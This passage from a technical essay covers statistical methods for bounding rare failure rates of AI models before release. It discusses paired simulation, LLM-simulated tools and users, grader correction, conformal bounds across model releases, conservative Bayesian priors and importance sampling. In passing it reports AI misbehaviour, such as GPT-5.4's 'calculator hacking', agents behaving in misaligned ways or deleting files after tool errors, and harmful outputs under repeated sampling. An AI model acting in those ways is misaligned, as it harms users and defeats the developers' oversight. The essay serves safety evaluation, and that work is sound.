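For the candidate with a real failure rate of 3% and a simulated rate of 2%, suppose the real and simulated outcomes disagree on 2% of tasks. The rates differ by one percentage point, so 1.5% of tasks fail only in reality and 0.5% fail only in the simulator. The variance of the real outcomes is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291, and the variance of the differences between real and simulated outcomes is 0.02 − 0.01², or 0.0199, which is 68% as large. With unlimited simulation, 684 real trials therefore give the same precision as 1,000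 real trials without simulation. With 10,000 simulated tasks, the developer needs 733 real trials for that precision.

This simulator matches the real outcome on 98% of tasks. If it matched on only 97%, with the same two failure rates, the variance of the differences would be 0.0299 and the simulator would be useless. A program that always predicted success would also be right on 97% of tasks.

Randomness in the candidate's responses also limits the benefit, because a simulator saves real trials only if it helps predict which tasks the candidate will fail. Suppose the candidate has a 3% chance of failing on each task, and the simulator reproduces this chance exactly. The simulated outcome is then independent of the real outcome on the same task, so the differences between them have twice the variance of the real outcomes. Averaging many simulated runs of each task removes the extra variance,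 but the result is still no better than using real trials alone.

The developer can limit the harm from a poor simulator by multiplying every simulated loss in the formula by a weight $\lambda$. The bias still cancels, and the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. With unlimited simulation, the variance is then $1-\rho^2$ times that of real trials alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated losses. In the example, the best weight is 0.73, which reduces the number of real trials needed from 68% to 64% of the number needed without simulation. If simulated and real losses are uncorrelated, the best weight is zero.

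However, the developer has to estimate the best weight, and estimating it from the same pairs can invalidate an exact guarantee. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that relies on the estimated correlation. As they added simulated runs, its intervals seemed to cover the true value less often.

A lower variance doesn't guarantee a tighter upper bound either. Suppose 1,000 pairs include 15 tasks that failed only in reality and 5 that failed only in the simulator, and the simulated failure rate is known to be 2%. Clopper–Pearson limits on the two kinds of disagreement, each at 97.5% confidence, give an upper bound of 4.3% on the real failure rate. If 30 of the 1,000 real trials failed, those trials alone give a tighter bound of 4.05%. To benefit from pairing, the developer needs a method that uses the paired differences directly, such as the betting bound.

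### Results from SureSim

Badithela and colleagues call their version SureSim. It combines the pairs and the extra simulated runs into one set of numbers and applies Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method to that set. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulated runs used objects from an existing library of 3D models.

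Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The researchers ran the analysis on 100 random selections of 60 pairs each. To reduce noise in the simulated scores, they averaged runs from 20 slightly different starting positions around each real one.

| Test | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
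|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose model, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the controller trained on one object, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The variances in the top two rows suggest that unlimited simulation could save 48% and 35% of real trials. The actual savings were smaller, probably in part because a valid interval must allow for differences anywhere between −1 and 1.

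In the easier positions, the robot nearly always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so no version of SureSim improved on real trials alone. This test is the most like an AI release, where failures are also uncommon.

The results also depend on whether the library objects resemble the real ones. In the test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on models of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. Although the simulator's bias on the real objects was only 0.005, the formula would lower the estimate from the measured 0.825 to about 0.78. The lower estimate would be right if the robot will mostly handle objects like those in the library, but wrong if it will handle objects like the real toys. Pairing corrects the simulator's errors on a given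 set of tasks, but not for differences between the tasks in two sets. A developer that pairs logged requests and then adds thousands of invented ones could have the same problem.

### Simulators that only choose the bets

Some real outcomes can't be paired, for instance because nobody recorded enough detail to recreate the task. Chen and Weng's method, which needs no pairs, uses simulators to supply the initial guess for a betting bound.

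The method starts with many simulators, each of which supplies an average score and a variance. Before every real trial, it combines these into one forecast, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the earlier real outcomes well. The forecast determines the bettor's stakes. Only the real outcome changes the bettor's wealth, so the guarantee holds even if every simulator is wrong.

Chen and Weng report that their intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those from nine other methods, 32.26% narrower with at most 30 real trials, and only 10% narrower with at most 10. The nine methods don't include SureSim, which could be applied to only one of their tasks, or the t-test and z-test, which they excluded for lacking a coverage guarantee. The average also doesn't show how much narrower their intervals were than those from the best of the nine.

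Much of the gain may come from a good range of initial guesses. The tests that replayed earlier robot trials had no matching simulators, so the researchers used sets of artificial distributions, the largest with 756 members. A deliberately biased set of seven narrowed the interval by an average of 22.9%, plus or minus 60%, so it must have widened the interval in some comparisons.

Even with a perfect simulator, this approach needs many real trials. In the game against a claimed failure rate of 1%, a sound response multiplies the wealth by at most 1/0.99, whatever the stake. A 95% bound below 1% requires the wealth to reach 20, which takes at least 299 real, sound responses in a row.

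Conformal prediction can similarly combine a simulator with real outcomes. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that warns drivers of danger. A simulator predicts how close other cars will come, and the system sets its warning threshold from real dangerous situations. About 20 of these are enough for the system to miss no more than 5% of dangerous situations on average. In the experiments, worse predictions caused more false alarms but didn't increase the number of missed dangers.

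### Language models as tools

For an AI assistant, the simulator is often another language model, which writes what a tool would have returned or what a user would have said. Williams and colleagues built a tool simulator for the coding agent Codex, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, each of which can involve hundreds of tool calls.

The researchers compared real and simulated endings of the same sessions. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw both endings in random order and had to pick the real one. When the simulator, also GPT-5.4, had no special help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

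The result of 11.6% shows a large gap. If real and simulated endings share a fraction $s$ of their probability, there is a chance of at least $s^2$ that both endings come from the shared part, where the judge can only guess. Its accuracy is therefore at most $1 - s^2/2$. The judge was right 88.4% of the time, so $s$ is at most 48%, and the total variation distance is at least 52%, ignoring sampling error. (Some of this distance may come from the agent, because GPT-5.4 produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones.)

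The 49.5% result doesn't set an upper limit on the distance. A better judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed, and a judge and simulator built on the same model may well have the same blind spots. The researchers had improved the instructions for both over eight rounds, but that doesn't guarantee that the judge is the best possible.

Even a perfect judge could miss an important gap between real and simulated sessions. Suppose one real session in 1,000 includes an unusual tool error that the simulator never produces, and the agent responds to half of these errors by deleting files. The error lets the judge recognise those sessions as real, but this raises its accuracy only from 50% to 50.05%. The real failure rate is 50 per 100,000 sessions, while the simulated rate is zero. The example is plausible, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to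 misaligned behaviour.

Comparing failure rates is more informative than asking a judge. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions with the simulated tools and found misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real sessions. This is evidence about the simulator's errors for GPT-5.4, but another model may use the tools differently.

### Language models as users

Several recent studies compare simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests such as returning an order. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and varied only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Developers often use one model as the customer, so their results may depend on which one they chose.

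The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. These included three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

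Some of this difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. If the agent's chance of success on a task is 15%, it fails all five simulated runs 44% of the time, so the hardest group probably includes tasks the agent could sometimes complete. Averaging across the six levels also partly cancels errors in opposite directions. The average success rate was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with Americans, although the typical difference at a single level was about 15 percentage points.

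The overall correction also averages over large differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Relative to the simulated 50%, the correction is +0.6 points for the first group and −10.6 for the second. A developer that collected pairs only from the first group would conclude the simulator was almost unbiased.

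*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also often rated the agent more generously than people did. An agent that handles angry or vague customers badly could therefore look better in simulation than it is.

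Checks on a simulator can miss errors that change the results. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced faults into simulated users and tested whether three existing sets of checks would catch them. One fault made the simulated user give more favourable feedback to a particular agent, which changed the agents' scores and ranking. None of the checks detected the fault.

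Simulated users can still help a developer decide what to test on real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customers to screen new versions of its support agent. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Across four versions that the bank had already deployed, simulated and real failure scores had a correlation of 0.74. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. With only four versions, unrelated scores that followed a bell curve would have a correlation at least this high about one time in eight.

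The simulated scores were also too inaccurate to use as failure rates. For the worst version, the simulated score was 0.556 and the real one 0.437. Experts who read a mixture of 50 real and 50 simulated chats from the latest version correctly identified 77 of the 100. Message length alone would have been a good clue, since across all four versions customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real chats and 22.4% of simulated ones.

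Nubank used simulation to narrow down the versions to try, but didn't rely on the simulated scores for its final decision. It tested the chosen agent on live customers, and the share who resolved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent.

### Correcting the grader

The prediction-powered formula also works if $f$ is an automatic grader's verdict and $Y$ is a careful human verdict on the same response. The developer has the grader score every response, has people check a random sample, and adds the average difference in that sample (human minus grader) to the grader's rate. Badithela and colleagues mention a similar use in astronomy, where people classify some galaxies as spiral or not and a computer vision model classifies many more.

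The earlier grader catches 95% of failures but also flags 2% of sound responses, so if the true failure rate is 1%, it flags 2.93% of responses. When people check a random sample, the failure rate they find will on average be 1.93 percentage points lower than the grader's. Subtracting that difference from the grader's rate brings the estimate back to 1%.

The correction removes the bias but can make the estimate less precise. Human and automatic verdicts disagree on 2.03% of responses, mostly because of false alarms. The differences between them therefore have a variance of 0.0199, twice the variance of the human verdicts. The developer would get a more precise estimate by averaging the human verdicts alone.

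The weight $\lambda$ solves this problem. About 32% of flagged responses are real failures, compared with almost none of the others, so the best weight is about 0.32, which counts each flag as about a third of a failure. With this weight, if the grader has scored a very large number of responses, the developer needs only 70% as many human verdicts as without the grader.

People can also check a larger share of the responses the grader flags than of the rest. Checking 500 flagged and 500 unflagged responses gives a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 1,000 responses picked at random. But the upper bound on the failure rate barely changes. If 162 of the flagged responses and none of the unflagged ones are failures, bounding each group separately gives 1.8% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.7% for ten failures among 1,000 random responses. This is because unflagged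 responses make up 97% of the total, and 500 checks without a failure can't rule out that the grader misses a failure in a small share of them.

All of this assumes the human verdict is correct. If reviewers miss the same subtle deception as the grader, the two verdicts agree and the correction leaves the error in place.

### Getting the pairs before release

A developer can correct its grader before release because people can check the candidate's replayed responses. Correcting a simulator is harder because each simulated result must be paired with the candidate's real behaviour in deployment, which doesn't exist yet.

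The pairs therefore have to come from a limited release. The candidate answers a random share of live requests, and the developer runs the same requests through the simulator and compares the losses. If only employees or selected customers get early access, the correction applies to their requests, on which the simulator may be more or less accurate than on everyone else's.

A limited release may not supply enough pairs for rare failures. If the developer collects 5,000 pairs and finds no real failure that the simulator missed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures is still 60 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4's entire rate of calculator hacking, 35.2 per 100,000, is below that bound. To correct a simulator before the candidate has served any users, the developer has to estimate the simulator's error from earlier models and assume that it is the same for the candidate.

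## Earlier releases as the sample

Suppose a simulator underestimated the failure rates of the last three models by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3, and the developer measured each factor on a million conversations. The developer now wants to claim that the simulator will underestimate the candidate's failure rate by a factor of at most 3. The three million conversations determine the three earlier factors almost exactly, but the claim is about a fourth model, so the developer has a sample of only three models to support it.

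This is easy to miss because every earlier step of the calculation counts conversations. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the simulator's error between models, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that one conversation contributes. The average error over $K$ releases with $n$ conversations each has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

Collecting more conversations per release shrinks only the right-hand term. The same limit applies to any claim that the candidate will resemble its predecessors, such as a claim that the grader will catch the same share of the candidate's failures as it did of theirs.

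### The limit set by the number of releases

Let $E_1, \dots, E_K$ be the errors for the past releases and $E_{K+1}$ the error for the candidate. The argument used for Czuber's counts applies here too: if all $K+1$ are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest. Therefore

$$P\big(E_{K+1} \le \max(E_1, \dots, E_K)\big) \ge \frac{K}{K+1}$$

This is split conformal prediction with releases as the calibration cases. If no two errors can be equal, the probability is exactly $K/(K+1)$. For any higher guarantee, the conformal margin is infinite.

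| Past releases | Guaranteed coverage of the largest past error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months of GPT-5. At that pace, 19 releases would take nearly four years, and the oldest would have little in common with the newest.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of errors allows a higher confidence level. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, Fisher's rule puts the 95% upper limit for the next one 3.4 standard deviations above the average of the past three. For past errors of a factor of 1.5, 2 and 3, the limit is a factor of 6.7. But this limit depends on the tail of the curve, and three errors are too few to check whether the tail has the right shape.

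### Sixty forecasts from three releases

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, one for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour in each of three releases. If all 60 forecast errors were exchangeable with one new error, the new error would be no larger than the largest of them with a probability of 60/61, or about 98%. If only the releases are exchangeable, the guaranteed probability is 75%.

To treat the 60 errors as exchangeable, a developer would have to assume that two errors from the same release are no more alike than two from different releases, and that no category is harder to forecast than another. Both assumptions are doubtful. The categories in a release share a replay environment, so one software fault can distort many forecasts. Williams and colleagues also suggest that their method had a fixed bias, which mainly affected categories whose rates had changed little. In the extreme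 case, all 20 errors in each release are identical, so the 60 errors contain only three different values and the coverage is 75%.

The larger number also applies to a narrower question. A developer will usually want to know whether any of the next release's 20 new errors will be worse than the worst so far. Even if all 80 errors were exchangeable, the probability that the worst was among the 60 old ones would again be 60/80, or 75%.

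A developer that leaves out the retrospective forecasts has only one release, GPT-5.4, and a guarantee of 50%.

### Conformal methods for grouped data

Statisticians have developed conformal methods for data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements on each of several patients. Here, each model is a group and its conversations are the cases. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish between predicting a new case from a group already in the data and predicting a case from a new group. A known group's own cases are enough for the first task. Before release, the candidate model is a new group, so the developer has to rely on conversations from earlier models.

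One method from Dunn and colleagues picks one case at random from each group and applies ordinary conformal prediction to them. This is valid because one case from each past group and one from the new group are exchangeable. But it discards most of the data, and the interval depends on the draw. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw on one simulated dataset with 100 groups, the lower end of the 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7. Averaging over many draws makes the result steadier.

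Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use all the cases at once. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that shuffling the groups, or the cases within a group, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Every past group gets the same total weight, however large it is, and divides it equally among its cases. If group $j$ has $N_j$ cases, the weights are

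$$\frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_j} \ \text{ for each case in group } j, \qquad \frac{1}{K+1} \ \text{ at infinity}$$

The developer finds the margin from these weights as in weighted conformal prediction. The margin is finite only if $1-\alpha$ is at most $K/(K+1)$, so three releases still can't support more than 75% coverage, however many conversations each logged. The logs do help below that limit. For 70% coverage, the developer averages the three models' score distributions with equal weight and takes the 93.3rd percentile of the result.

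Dunn and colleagues also tried leaving out the weight at infinity, which gives a finite margin at any level. Lee and colleagues later proved that this pooling method has coverage of at least $(1-\alpha)K/(K+1)$, so a nominal 90% margin from three releases is guaranteed only 67.5% coverage. In one of Dunn and colleagues' simulations, which had 100 cases per group, pooling fell short of its 90% target when there were up to about 35 groups. Lee and colleagues compared the methods using ten calibration groups of two cases each and a target of 80%. Pooling covered 76.6% of new cases, while their own method covered 85.5% with intervals about a quarter wider.

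A small live trial adds a few cases from the candidate itself. Lee and colleagues' method can't use them, but *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends it so that it can. The extended method picks one past group at random, removes it from the calibration data and treats the new group as if it will be the same size as the removed one. It uses half of the new group's early cases to adjust the predictions to that group and adds the rest to the calibration data.

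Suppose there are three past releases with 20 forecast errors each, and a trial has revealed a random 10 of the candidate's 20. The weight at infinity is then 22%, so the highest coverage with a finite margin rises only from 75% to 78%. The trial mainly helps by making the predictions fit the candidate better, which can make the margin smaller. Mallick and colleagues also assume that a group's size is unrelated to its behaviour. A developer breaks that assumption if it withdraws a badly behaved model early and so logs fewer conversations from it.

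### Transferring a simulator's error

Simulator error has usually been measured for very few models. OpenAI compared replay with production on a model's own contexts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Two models would support 67% at best, and OpenAI changed its methods between them. The study that recruited customers in four countries tested one agent, GPT-4o, which supports 50%. Nubank's four versions support 80%. More conversations or participants would make each measured error more precise but would not raise these percentages.

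A simulator's error may also differ between a candidate and its predecessors, because it depends on how each model uses the simulator. Suppose a real search tool times out on 1% of calls, the simulated one never does, and the agent fails whenever a call times out. The simulator then misses failures on 1% of tasks for an agent that searches once per task, and on 39% for an agent that searches 50 times.

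Developers who have kept their old models and the matching production records can enlarge the sample without waiting for new releases, by running today's simulator on all of those models. Errors from an older version of the simulator don't count, because they come from a different procedure. A sample enlarged this way consists mostly of old models, which may be poor guides to a new one.

### Whether releases are exchangeable

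The order of releases often matters. If a simulator's error grows with each release because newer models take on longer tasks, the newest error is always the largest, so the coverage is zero instead of 75%. If the error shrinks with each release, the largest past error always covers the new one but is higher than necessary.

Successive models also share training data and methods. Dependence alone doesn't break exchangeability, as the two-coin example showed, but exchangeability fails if each model resembles its immediate predecessor more than earlier ones. The developer could give recent releases more weight, but this would reduce the effective size of an already very small sample.

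Developers also train each model to correct the faults they found in the last one, so the worst past failure may be the least likely to recur. The next serious failure may be one that nobody has looked for. Nobody had looked for calculator hacking, for example, when it appeared in GPT-5.1.

It isn't clear that each release should count as a single unit. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain part of this.

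Benchmark scores allow a larger test of how well older models predict newer ones. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about 23% of the possible scores available. For each of 27 newer models, they fitted a predictor to the scores of models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The table gives the median error, in score points, for the typical new model.

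| Scores revealed | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Part of this improvement comes from the measure itself, which counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and 10 are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on scores that were actually predicted. The result with one revealed score is therefore the best guide to what older models contribute. An error of 9 points may be acceptable to someone deciding whether to run an expensive benchmark, but it is too large for estimating a failure rate near 1%. In addition, most of the benchmarks measure ability, which may be easier to predict than misbehaviour.

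Zeng and Papailiopoulos also sorted the models by date and predicted the newest third from either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave smaller errors (p = 0.002). If models were exchangeable, the choice of third should not affect the errors. Some of the difference could come from the benchmarks, since developers report newer models' results on different ones.

Another of their tests suggests how to choose predecessors. Removing models whose scores closely tracked the new model's made the predictions worse, while removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect. The evidence on developers is weak, because the p-value on one of the two measures was 0.011, just above the threshold of 0.01. Still, a shared product name may be a poor reason to expect similar behaviour.

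### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors of safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, also have to combine a short test record with experience from elsewhere. In Bayesian inference, they start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and update it with the test results. But they can rarely justify a complete prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which the assessor states only a few probabilities and then finds the worst result among all the priors that fit them.

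Suppose a developer is 75% confident, before testing, that the candidate fails in a certain serious way in at most 1 in a million responses. It then tests 10,000 responses and sees no such failure. How likely are the next 10,000 to be free of failures too?

The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in a million, the highest rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 25% at a single higher rate $b$. With confidence $p$, threshold $c$, $n$ tests and $m$ future responses, the probability of no future failures is

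$$\frac{p(1-c)^{n+m} + (1-p)(1-b)^{n+m}}{p(1-c)^n + (1-p)(1-b)^n}$$

The method uses the value of $b$ that makes this as small as possible. A very high $b$ reduces it only slightly, because such a model would almost certainly have failed the test. A model with $b$ close to 1 in a million would pass the test but rarely fail afterwards. The worst value is in between, at about 7.8 per 100,000. A model with that value has a 46% chance of getting through 10,000 responses without a failure, and the formula gives 0.788/0.857, or 91.9%.

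The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence and for a longer period of use. Each entry is the lowest probability of no failures that is consistent with the stated belief.

| Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Next 10,000, before testing | Next 10,000, after testing | Next 100,000, before testing | Next 100,000, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 82.0% | 45.2% | 53.9% |
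| 75% | 74.3% | 91.9% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 96.4% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

Experience with earlier models can supply the confidence in the left-hand column. If three past releases all had rates of at most 1 in a million and the candidate is exchangeable with them, the $K/(K+1)$ limit suggests 75% confidence. That figure is an average over all the records the releases might have had, so it takes a further judgement to adopt it as a belief after seeing three good releases. The developer must also know the past rates. Showing with 95% confidence that one model's rate is at most 1 in a million takes about three million graded responses without a failure.

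A claim of improvement can serve the same purpose. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the predecessor's failure rate is at most 1 in a million, and 90% confident that the candidate's rate is no higher. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the developer can be at least 85% confident that the candidate's rate is also at most 1 in a million. This gives a 95.0% chance of no failures in the next 10,000 responses. But the developer needs separate evidence of improvement for each kind of failure, since a new model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, as GPT-5.4 did.

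The result for the longer period depends mostly on the prior. For a developer who starts at 75%, 10,000 clean tests raise it only from 67.9% to 73.4%. The same tests have a much larger effect on the result for the next 10,000 responses, raising it from 74.3% to 91.9%. More clean tests would raise both results, but never above 99.0% for the shorter period and 90.5% for the longer one, because the prior doesn't distinguish between rates below 1 in a million.

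Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the stated beliefs, the results, the statistical model and the claim. The method doesn't protect against a developer who states too much confidence. The calculation above also assumes that responses fail independently.

A developer who avoids the prior and simply expects the candidate to behave like its predecessors still relies on the same belief, but without giving it a number. Once there is a number, a reviewer can ask what supports it. Nine exchangeable releases with good records would support about 90%, so a developer who has three and enters 90% needs other evidence for the difference.

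## Bounds on rare failures

The earlier figure of three million clean responses for a failure rate of 1 in a million comes from a short calculation. If the candidate's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

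This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a sample without failures. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. The table gives the number of cases needed to lower the bound to each of three rates.

| Upper limit at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
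| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

As with any Clopper–Pearson bound, the developer has to fix the number of cases in advance, so it can't move to the next column after seeing a failure. A good model can also fail the test by chance. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 responses.

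Grading is harder at this scale too. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 sound responses, 30 million cases produce about 300 false alarms. People can check 300 responses, but they can't search the other 30 million for failures that the grader missed.

Replay makes it easier to collect cases, but collecting enough to catch the rarest failures is still impractical. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is 9.5%. If none of the conversations contains the failure, the developer gets an upper limit on its rate of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

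### From one response to a whole deployment

A tiny failure rate per response can still make a failure almost certain over a whole deployment. If failures are independent and the rate is $R$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ responses is

$$1 - (1-R)^N$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% over a million responses, 63% over ten million and 99.995% over a hundred million.

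*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to 1 in a million. It produces one harmful response a day on average. Some days have several and others have none, so the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. Over a week, the chance is 99.9%.

They also measured the effect of repeated sampling on real models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

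Ruling out even one failure therefore takes far more tests than the deployment has responses. The developer needs about 58 million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the next million responses have at least a 95% chance of containing no failure. Lowering that chance to 50% still requires 4.3 million tests.

### Concentrating tests on suspect traffic

To estimate the rate of rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means testing the riskiest kinds of context more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1% of traffic is suspect and that the candidate fails on 1 in 1,000 of those contexts and never elsewhere, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In 100,000 random cases, the developer would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If half the cases came from the suspect traffic, the developer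 would expect 50 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%.

An upper bound doesn't benefit in the same way, because it must also cover failures in the other 99%. Suppose that the developer splits the 100,000 cases equally and sees no failures at all. With 50,000 clean cases in each group, the limit for each at 97.5% confidence is 7.4 in 100,000, so the overall bound at 95% confidence is

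$$0.01 \times 7.4 + 0.99 \times 7.4 = 7.4 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

For 100,000 clean random cases, the bound is 3.0. The suspect traffic contributes only 0.07 to the 7.4, and the rest comes from ordinary traffic, which now has half as many cases. A joint calculation, which does not split the 5% error allowance between the groups, lowers the bound to 5.9, still about twice the bound from random sampling.

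To improve on random sampling, the developer needs to know something else about the ordinary traffic. The next table uses the joint calculation with the same 100,000 clean cases.

| What the developer knows about the other 99% | Overall bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.9 |
| It fails no more often than the suspect traffic | 3.0 |
| It fails at most a tenth as often | 0.6 |
| It fails at most a hundredth as often | 0.12 |
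| It can't fail | 0.06 |

The bottom row can be realistic. If the failure is deleting a user's files and the candidate has no access to files in the other 99% of contexts, it can't fail there. The rows above it are harder to justify, even with the predecessor's record, because the candidate could fail in places where the predecessor didn't.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling extends the same idea from groups to individual cases. The developer samples from a distribution that makes failures common, then multiplies each loss by a likelihood ratio to recover the original rate. When the context is fixed and only the model's responses vary, the developer can sample from an altered version of the candidate:

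$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\ell(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the candidate writes response $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the altered model fails half the time, and each failing response is 5 million times as probable under it as under the candidate. If 50 of 100 sampled responses are failures, the estimate of the candidate's failure rate is 0.5 divided by 5 million, or 1 in 10 million. Its standard error is 10% of the estimate. Sampling from the candidate would take 10 million responses on average to produce one failure.

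Angell and colleagues alter a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They get the vector from the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe examples. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling used 10,000 responses per query, and the main comparison left out queries for which none of these was harmful, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

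*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) retrains the model's weights instead. The method needs no examples of the failure, only a signal that tends to rise as the model gets closer to failing, such as the probability of a command that the failure requires. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included, at estimating how often particular tokens appear when their probabilities are between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. The researchers chose small models and simple events so that they could check the true probabilities.

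These estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model produces only some kinds of failure. Suppose that 90% of the candidate's failures are of a kind that the altered model almost never produces. The 100 samples will almost certainly contain only the other kind, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. The weights will look stable and the standard error small. The method is still correct on average, because very rarely a failure of the missed kind appears with an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

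The developer can protect against this by drawing half the samples from the candidate itself and weighting each response by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2. But if 100,000 such samples contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6 in 100,000, because only the 50,000 samples from the candidate could have included a kind of failure that the altered model never produces.

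### Extrapolating from a model's activations

A different approach is to estimate the probability of a failure that never appears in the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, they estimate how often the model produces an output that is too rare to find by random sampling.

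Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. They counted it as a failure when the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which would give a zero-failure limit of about 1 in 22,000. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To measure them, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution.

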